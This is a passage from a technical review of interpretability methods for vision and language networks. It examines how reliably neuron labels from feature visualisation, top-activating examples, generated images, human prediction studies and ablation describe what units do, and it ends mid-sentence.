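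This weakens the suspicion that recognisable pictures are only a product of constraints chosen to please people. The noise still matters, though, because for very small changes the gradient is by definition the direction in which the score rises fastest. The network responds to both the pictures and the noise, and Satkiewicz and colleagues mainly demonstrated this for classes, where the right label is already known.

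Even with constraints, the image that produces the highest activation isn't always the easiest to recognise. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain responses. Several searches for an image that activates a face-selective area all produced face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye. That is reasonable for illustrating a known preference for faces, but for a unit whose function is unknown, it would again favour whatever a person finds easiest to name.

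### How a network processes optimised images

A good optimised image of a cat should affect a network in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1, which Olah and colleagues had also studied. They used units in the last layer because each stands for one class, so its correct label is known. They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each, using the method of Olah and colleagues.

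They then compared the activations that pairs of images produced in each layer, using a rank correlation. This is high when the same units are relatively active for both images. To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ the average between photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.20, and an optimised cat image and a cat photograph at 0.21. The similarity is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the optimised image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one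 another.

The similarity was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimised cat image resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of flowers or pizzas do. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of the classes the network learned. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimised images may be even more unusual than these photographs, but that would also make them a poor guide to how the network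 responds to photographs.

Treating each position in a layer's grids as a separate value weakens the comparison. An optimised image with scattered cat faces could activate the same channels as a photograph of one cat, but in different places. Two photographs of cats also differ in this way, though probably less. The result is therefore good evidence that optimised images affect the network differently, but weaker evidence that the unit's label is wrong, since the labels in this experiment were right.

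Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made optimised images for the class units of several networks and had each network classify the images made for it. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 21.3% of the images made with Olah and colleagues' method and 29.4% of those made with MACO, a 2023 method. An image can thus strongly activate the unit it was made for and activate another class's unit even more.

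Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of reference photographs, instead of trying to maximise the activation. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of these images as intended. CLIP, which wasn't used to make them, recognised 66.6%, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the images were also closer to the correct class.

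These are large improvements, but the reference pictures for a hidden unit are the image patches that activate it most, so any bias in that selection carries over to the new image.

Zhou and colleagues also want the images to stay close to photographs. Instead of searching for one best image, they have an image generator produce samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the generator considers image $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly high activations count. They tested this on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, using a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Human raters scored how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator with text. But a clear concept can still be the wrong one, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge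 that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses.

Vis-Lens, the system described in *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026), uses a learned image model to generate realistic pictures for a unit or brain region without a separate search for each picture. Such methods make labels easier to assign, but they are less likely to reveal the patterns an attacker would use, because a model of natural images assigns those patterns low probability.

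### Units with the same extremes

An optimised image shows, at best, which image activates a unit most. Some methods also compute the image that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that these two extremes reveal little about how the unit responds to the images in between.

Their proof uses two simple functions. Let $x$ run from 0, the image that activates a unit least, to 1, the image that activates it most, with blends of the two in between. One unit stays silent until halfway and then rises steadily. The other rises steadily until halfway and then stays at its maximum:

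$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2x-1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

| Position between the two images | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two units have the same two extreme images, with the same activations for them, but respond differently to every image in between. At the halfway point, one unit's activation is 0 and the other's is 1, the maximum. A slight tilt in the flat parts would make each extreme unique without changing much else. Someone who has seen only the extremes can't tell the units apart. The safest prediction for the halfway image is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both units.

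The theorem makes this general. Let $D$ be any rule for predicting a unit's activations from its two extreme images and their values. For every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which the rule is badly wrong on some image:

$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Always guessing the midpoint of the range does at least as well, without looking at the images. The theorem still holds if one knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation only rises in one direction. In these cases, even predicting whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum is no easier. Prediction can become possible if the activation is known to change slowly enough as the image changes, but ordinary units are unlikely to meet this condition because small adversarial changes to an image can have large effects on their activations.

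This worst-case result means that optimised images are not guaranteed to be informative, but they may still be informative for many trained units. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which people saw a unit's optimised images and then guessed which of two photographs activated the unit strongly. They did better than chance, though real photographs helped people more than optimised images did. One photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, so the task did not test the middle of the range.

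Geirhos and colleagues also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people made better predictions when the first steps of the optimisation ran in a straighter line (the correlation between the angle of the turns and people's scores was −0.36). A second measure of straightness, covering the whole optimisation, showed no relationship with the scores, so straightness is only weak evidence of which units can safely be judged from their top-scoring and optimised images.

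A single optimised image can also suggest too narrow a label. For one unit, Olah and colleagues' optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When they generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Fur texture was therefore a better description than dog heads, and the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. However, requiring variety can add unrelated details that only make the images different.

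Finally, Geirhos and colleagues showed that a model's maker can make its optimised images misleading, so outside auditors should not rely on them.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Top-scoring photographs avoid some of these problems because they are real images, which the network processes normally. But they show only a unit's strongest responses. The top ten of 50,000 photographs are only 0.02% of the collection, and two units can have the same top ten but respond differently to the rest. Olah and colleagues note that a dataset also lets researchers look at weaker activations, and doing so routinely would help.

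The choice of cut-off can also matter. High activations are usually rare, so many of the images above a threshold may be only just above it, and a slightly higher threshold would replace them with others. In a simple simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a small increase in the target activation changed the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with a hard cut-off as with a method that gave more weight to higher activations without excluding any.

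The top-scoring examples also depend on the dataset, which is a larger problem. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model, using sentences instead of images. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The three lists suggest clear but unrelated labels for the same neuron.

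Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections and had two people look for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Lists for random directions had patterns about as often as those for neurons (82%), so a clear pattern isn't evidence that the network uses a particular neuron for anything.

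The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one cluster and have a lot in common, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Each collection of sentences covers a different region of the space of possible activations, so the top sentences in another collection may share something else. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per list and another found 0.56.

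Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, far more often than expected by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows similar advice for neurons that predict a particular next word, using top examples from at least two kinds of text. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one context.

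Dong and colleagues' bird-head unit can be read as an image version of this illusion. The attacked photographs are in effect a second dataset, and a label based only on ordinary photographs doesn't show how the unit responds to them.

### Noise in the test images

Small changes to the dataset can change the labels. In 2023, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng tested this in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* by adding random noise to the images used by network dissection and by MILAN, a labelling method that writes free-form descriptions. Both methods first choose a firing threshold from the unit's activations on these images, so noise can affect the threshold as well as the regions where the unit fires.

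Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps, changed the labels of up to 28% of units. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the same kind of network that contains unit 150, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed more than 17% of network dissection's labels and more than 40% of MILAN's. Labels were generally less stable in later layers than in earlier ones.

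Srivastava and colleagues got much larger effects by computing the changes to the images instead of using random noise. Altering fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255 per pixel, changed network dissection's labels for 96% of the tested units in the last convolutional layer. One unit's label changed from "bus" to "bed". Labels for objects were easier to change than labels for colours and textures, which fits the pattern Dong and colleagues found in the units themselves.

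The result with random noise is more surprising, since random changes mostly cancel out in a unit's weighted sum. The labels probably change because the labelling method chooses the highest-scoring label, however small its lead. If "airplane" has an overlap of 9.0% and "bird" has 8.9%, a tiny change in where the unit fires can reverse their order, even though the unit behaves almost as before. Some of the new labels may also mean nearly the same as the old ones. In Srivastava and colleagues' examples of computed changes, MILAN's "plants" became "green grass", although "birds" became "human faces". Repeating the labelling with different faint noise, and reporting the second-highest label as well as the highest, would show which labels have a secure lead.

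## Testing a label on inputs

A label with a secure lead over the runner-up may still fit the unit badly, because the other candidates may fit even worse. To measure how well a label fits, researchers compare it with the unit's activations on ordinary inputs or on inputs made for the test.

### Precision, recall and rare concepts

A "bird" unit can go wrong in two ways, by firing when there is no bird or by staying silent when there is one. Precision measures the first kind of error and recall the second:

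$$\text{precision} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{unit fires}), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\text{unit fires} \mid \text{concept})$$

The unit from the earlier example fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" has a precision of 3/3 but a recall of only 3/6, while "dog" has a recall of 2/2 and a precision of 2/3. Only "pet" has perfect precision and recall. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is low if either is low.

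Some researchers swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. This report uses the definitions above.

Precision can be very low for a rare concept even if the unit seems accurate. Unit 150, the "airplane" unit, had a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. Suppose that it is right 85.6% of the time on airplanes and also 85.6% of the time on everything else. Two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are airplanes, so a set of 100,000 images with equal numbers from each class contains 200 airplanes and 99,800 other images. The unit fires on about 171 of the airplanes and about 14,371 of the other images:

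$$\text{precision} = \frac{171}{171 + 14{,}371} \approx 0.012$$

Only about 1 firing in 85 is for an airplane.

This assumes that the two success rates are equal, but balanced accuracy gives only their average. If the unit fired on 75% of airplanes and stayed silent on 96.2% of other images, the average would still be 85.6%, but only 1 firing in 26 would be for an airplane. If it fired on 71.2% of airplanes and never on anything else, which also averages 85.6%, every firing would be for an airplane. So when the concept is rare, we can infer very little about what a firing means from balanced accuracy alone.

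Precision and recall both need a threshold for firing. Correlation scoring doesn't, because it compares the unit's actual activations with those predicted from the label. The score is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship. Suppose a unit's activations on four texts are 0, 2, 4 and 10, and someone who has read the label predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10. The correlation is 0.80, although the prediction for the third text is far too high.

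### Two checks on the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that most ways of testing a label fit one framework. Each test lists the unit's activation on every input, lists the degree to which the concept is present in each, and calculates a score from the two lists. Tests differ in how they calculate the score, who or what decides whether the concept is present, whether they use whole images, pixels or words, and which inputs they include. The inputs should differ from those that produced the label, because a label can fit its original examples too closely.

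The framework makes it possible to test the scores. If a label is right, then making it worse should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues made labels worse in two ways:

- Missing labels: they removed half of the marks that show where the concept is present, chosen at random. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats.
- Extra labels: they added marks to random inputs until there were twice as many. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs.

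A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both checks, on real units and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real units in vision and language models.

| Score | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
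| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Correlation on top-scoring and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |

Two other scores passed: cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds.

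The most common test of a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label describes them. This test can't detect a label that is too broad, because it measures only precision, the share of those inputs that the label fits. If a unit fires only on dogs, "animal" would score as well as "dog". Raters used a version of this test in 2017 when they judged 71% of network dissection's labels descriptive. Network dissection itself chooses labels by how much the unit's activations overlap with the labeled concept, and this score falls when a label is too broad or too narrow.

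Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose someone removes the mark "airplane" from 100 of the 200 airplanes in the example of unit 150 above. The unit still fires on 85.6% of the airplanes that remain marked. The other 100 now count as "everything else", but they are a tiny part of that group's 99,900 images. Balanced accuracy falls only from 85.60% to 85.56%, so it would barely distinguish the right label from one that covers half of the airplanes.

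Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units with a known role, such as the class units in a network's last layer. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88, while overlap and F1 reached 0.81. Correlation computed on a mixture of top-scoring and random inputs reached only 0.66. The researchers present the two checks as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes them can still be misleading.

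### GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, OpenAI ran one of the largest labelling projects, using GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activation on every word of ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

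Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each one, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of texts for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the rest.

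Even for the labels with the best scores, the neurons fired on an average of only 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence with "Wednesday" but not to one with "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. The labels were therefore far better than random pairings, but unreliable as descriptions of when a neuron fires.

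Any activation above zero counted as firing. A higher threshold might have removed some of the stray responses, but the neurons would also have failed to fire on more of the examples that fit their labels.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can have an excellent score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half of the things it names. The five top-scoring texts all contain "2000", so they can't reveal the mistake unless one also happens to contain "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

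$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The label would therefore keep a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. The extra-labels check detects this problem. Testing the label on texts written to contain "2001" would reveal it immediately.

Labels are also written in ordinary language, which is vague, and no score can remove that difficulty. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, so someone has to settle this before counting errors. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest, which requires intervening in the network.

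*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows another weakness in the scores from top-scoring and random texts. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, it compares GPT-4's predictions with a rule that ignores the label and predicts the same high activation for every word in the five top-scoring texts and zero for every other word. The rule's average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, and GPT-4's was 0.160. The comparison was not fair, because GPT-4 did not know which texts were the top-scoring ones and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. But it does show that a correlation of about 0.2 on these texts is possible without knowing anything about what a neuron responds to.

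Chen also found evidence that the labels contain real information. When another model predicted activations from GPT-4's labels, the average correlation was 0.197, and it fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the labels between neurons. Comparing a label's score with the score of a shuffled label takes little compute and would make many published scores easier to interpret.

Researchers still use correlation scores, though methods for writing labels have improved. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, then has a language model rewrite the label for each meaning several times, using the correlation score as feedback. Average scores for three newer language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, and rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of this. The method found between 2.2 and 5.5 meanings per neuron on average.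 If a neuron has several meanings, a label that describes only one of them would be too narrow, even if it described that meaning perfectly.

### How far a score carries over to new images

Any label's score is based on a limited set of inputs and would be slightly different on another set. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large the difference can be. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that matches a unit, whereas training searches for a network that matches human concepts on a set of examples. The same mathematics can therefore be used to put a bound on how misleading the examples are.

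Let $n$ be the number of test images and $|C|$ the number of candidate labels. For accuracy, the measured score $\hat s$ and the true score $s$ satisfy

$$|\hat s - s| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all candidate labels at once, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The number of candidates matters because searching a long list makes it more likely that some wrong label fits the test images by luck. With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 images and a probability of 95%, the margin is about 0.01.

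The margin is wider for other scores because fewer images provide evidence. For overlap, $n$ counts only the images that show the concept or activate the unit. If there are 1,000 of these, the margin rises to 0.07. The label with the highest measured overlap could then be up to 0.15 worse than the best candidate, since its measured overlap may be too high and the best candidate's too low. Another popular score, the AUC, is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For a concept as rare as airplanes in ImageNet, the AUC's margin would be 0.23 even with all 50,000 images. These margins are worst cases and the actual errors are usually smaller, but small differences between labels for rare concepts still deserve little trust.

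Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of candidate labels instead of one. They create 100 new test sets by drawing images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method on each. They then collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A unit gets a single label if the result never changes, and a longer list if the result is unstable. On ResNet-50, the sets from network dissection were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, which produced some abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

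The set has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the best label only if that label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds all others by a fixed margin. Usually nobody can check this for a hidden unit. The new images must also come from the same source as the test images. Yan and colleagues describe a neuron in a chest X-ray model that appears to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to a particular hospital's markings. If the markings and the disease occur together in the test images, the wrong label can have a high score and a narrow margin of error, and the mistake will appear only on images from elsewhere.

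### Images made or chosen to test a label

Generating new images is one way to separate things that usually occur together. Kopf and colleagues developed CoSy, which gives a unit's label to an image generator and measures the unit's response to the resulting pictures. If the label is right, the pictures should activate the unit more than a control set of ordinary photographs does. The main score is the AUC. For example, if two generated pictures have activations of 5 and 9, and two control photographs have activations of 1 and 6, the generated picture has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

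Kopf and colleagues checked the method on class units, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The units also responded similarly to generated pictures and real photographs of the same class.

For hidden units near the output, the results depended heavily on the labelling method. INVERT's labels averaged between 0.73 and 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect's between 0.78 and 0.95, but MILAN's averaged only 0.44 to 0.65. Labels for units in earlier layers generally scored lower. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, since labels such as "white areas" and "nothing" are hard to turn into pictures. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be understandable in the first place.

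Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy as a benchmark to evaluate LINE in 2026, but CoSy can't reliably detect a label that is too narrow. If a unit fires on all cats and its label is "black cat", every generated picture will show a black cat and activate the unit. The control set may contain other cats, but too few to lower the score much. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated inputs share this weakness, because nobody has marked which of the other images also show the concept.

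A labelling method may name something that merely accompanies what a unit responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. Many of its top-scoring photographs show cats sitting in cartons, so a labelling method may choose "cat". For each top-scoring photograph, the paper's method finds a near miss, the most similar photograph that activates the unit less than average. If the near miss shows a cat without a carton, "cat" is probably wrong.

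They use these pairs to choose a better label. CLIP turns each photograph into a list of numbers, $\phi^+$ for the one that activates the unit and $\phi^-$ for the near miss, both scaled to length 1. The method then removes what the two have in common:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,(\phi^+ \cdot \phi^-)\,\phi^-$$

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for cartons and the second for cats, with $\phi^+ = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\phi^- = (0, 1)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is (0.8, 0), which removes the cat component entirely. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the result is (0.8, 0.3), which halves it.

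Using near misses changed the label of one unit in ResNet-50 from "resort area" to "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts. Pictures generated from the new labels activated the units 14% more strongly on average than pictures generated from SemanticLens labels, and 6% more strongly than those from CLIP-Dissect labels. SemanticLens is a similar method that doesn't use near misses. Another method's labels correlated better with the units' responses to ordinary photographs, so the size of the benefit depends on how the labels are scored. The method can also remove too much of a label's meaning. For a feature that responded to elephants, the near misses showed other animals in the same landscape, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a kind of plant.

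The same pairs could be a strict test of a finished label. If "cat" fits both photographs but the unit fires on only one, the label has failed on a case where the relevant difference is fairly easy to see.

### Asking people to predict a unit

Researchers can also skip the written label and test whether people understand the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people guessed which of two photographs activated a unit more.

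For units in Inception V1, participants were right 92% of the time with real photographs as a guide and 82% with optimised images; guessing would give 50%. With only one strongly activating image as a guide, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for optimised images. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Units the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, which counters the suspicion that published examples are unusually clear.

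Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. When shown real photographs as a guide, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more images, were no easier to predict than those in Inception V1, which was almost a decade old.

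Both results come from test photographs with extremely high or low activations. Performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations.

The participants' success also doesn't show what the unit responds to. If the unit responds to a faint texture that usually appears with birds, a participant who picks the photograph with the bird will still be right nearly every time. Borowski and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing adversarial examples.

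### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A simple classifier that used the network's neurons classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 91.8% accuracy, a record at the time. OpenAI reported that one neuron contained "almost all of the sentiment signal", and that neuron became well known for its apparent ability to tell positive from negative reviews.

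In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this claim on four collections of reviews by training new classifiers with and without the neuron.

| Neurons available to the classifier | Film sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
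| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The last row supports the label, since using this neuron alone classifies between 84% and 92% of reviews correctly. But the middle row shows that the other neurons contain nearly all the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the film sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. "Sentiment" is thus a good description of what this neuron's activation correlates with, but the neuron isn't necessary for judging sentiment, and the network also stores sentiment in other neurons. A high score for the label can't show whether the neuron is necessary or unique, because the score is measured on that neuron alone.

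Donnelly and Roegiest also added one word to the end of each review. Adding "Wonderful" to the film sentences reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all neurons from 91.8% to 52.2%, and "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2%. For the long reviews, one word had little effect, but ten words reduced accuracy to about 50%. The classifier read the neurons' values at the end of the text, where the last words have the most influence. Averaging the values over the whole text mostly solved the problem.

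This attack shows that a high score on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a serious weakness. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary sentences but close to guessing when every sentence ended in the same extra word. The attack differs from an invisible change to an image because a reader can see the extra word, and it targeted the classifier rather than the sentiment neuron.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later reported a similar signal in a range of newer language models, where one direction, not necessarily a single neuron, mostly captures sentiment.

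### Why these tests miss adversarial inputs

All of these tests sample inputs, and the samples almost never include adversarial ones. Photographs and texts from existing collections have not been adversarially altered, and image generators imitate ordinary pictures. Near misses come from the same collections as the images they resemble, and people who predict activations rely on what they can see.

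Testing a label on a larger random sample doesn't rule out adversarial examples. If a unit makes no mistakes on 50,000 random photographs, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than about 0.006% of photographs from the same source. This limits how common mistakes are, but an attacker needs only one altered version of each photograph that makes the unit misfire. Such versions could exist for all 50,000 photographs without affecting the test result. The guarantees from Yan and colleagues have the same limitation, because they apply only to new images from the same source as the test images.

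Adding random changes to the test images hardly helps either, because random changes almost never line up with a unit's weights the way an attack does. A unit can therefore pass every test in this family even if an attacker can switch it on or off at will. Detecting this requires a deliberate search for inputs on which the label fails.

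## Testing a label by intervening in the network

The tests so far compare a label with the inputs that make a unit fire, but they can't show how the firing affects the network's output. To measure that, researchers keep the input the same and change the unit's activation directly. The simplest change is ablation, which sets the unit's output to zero or another fixed value. Researchers can also force the unit to fire, or give it the activation it has on a different input.

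### When a unit fires and what its firing does

A unit's incoming weights determine which inputs make it fire, and its outgoing weights determine how its firing affects the next layer. Suppose two units have identical incoming weights and fire on photographs of airplanes, but one raises the score for "runway" while the other lowers the score for "beach". Any test based only on activations would give them the same label, because they fire on the same images. But on those images, removing the first unit would lower the "runway" score, while removing the second would raise the "beach" score.

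Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Lehky and Sejnowski trained a small network to infer a surface's curvature from its shading. Some of the network's hidden units responded best to bars and edges, much like the neurons in the visual cortex often described as edge detectors. Someone who knew only what excited these units would have taken them for edge detectors too, even though the network's task was to measure curvature.

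Geirhos and colleagues looked for silent units, which never fire on any of the roughly 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set. Counting every position in a layer's grids as a separate unit, they found that 2.28% to 4.36% of units in three ResNets were silent, but only 0.20% to 0.69% of whole channels were. Images optimised to activate silent channels still looked normal, so a person could easily have labelled these channels even though they had no effect on the network's answer for any training image.

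Geirhos and colleagues also added silent units to a network. They replaced a unit's output $y$ with $y + \Delta y$, where $\Delta y$ comes from a new unit whose strongly negative bias keeps it at zero on photographs. Optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so they overcome the bias, and the new unit determines what the optimised image looks like. The researchers used this method to give all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical optimised images. The network's accuracy didn't change, and it gave the same answer as before on all 10,000 photographs from a separate collection.

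A unit that outputs zero on ordinary photographs could still matter under attack if an attacker can activate it. Ablating the unit on those photographs would not reveal this, because its output is already zero.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues ablated units in the last convolutional layer of the network that contains unit 150, the "airplane" unit. They set the units' outputs to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. They used balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 50%. They ranked the units by importance on the training photographs and then measured the effect of removal on different photographs, which reduces the risk of picking units that seemed important only by luck.

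The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

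The intact network does 31.4 points better than guessing on ski resorts. Removing four units, less than 1% of the layer, eliminates more than half of that advantage. Keeping only the 20 most important units preserves 27.7 points of it, although the network can then recognise almost nothing else. On average across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

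Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect on the network's recognition of ski resorts, not for their labels. The labels nevertheless name things one expects at a ski resort, which is good evidence that they reflect something about the units' role.

If removing a unit labeled "snow" makes a network worse at recognizing ski resorts, that is evidence that the network uses the unit for this task, but weaker evidence that "snow" is exactly the right label. A unit that responds to a faint texture common in photographs of snow could have the same label, and removing it could do the same damage. A stricter test would check whether removing the unit also harms recognition of other snowy scenes but not of ski resorts photographed in summer.

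The size of the effect also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that ReLU units often output zero, so later layers can handle zeros, whereas a constant average may be an unusual input for them. Some of the damage from an ablation can therefore come from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

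### Do selective units matter?

Removing the 20 units for ski resorts hardly changed the network's accuracy over all classes. Morcos and colleagues had drawn a sceptical conclusion from results of this kind. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

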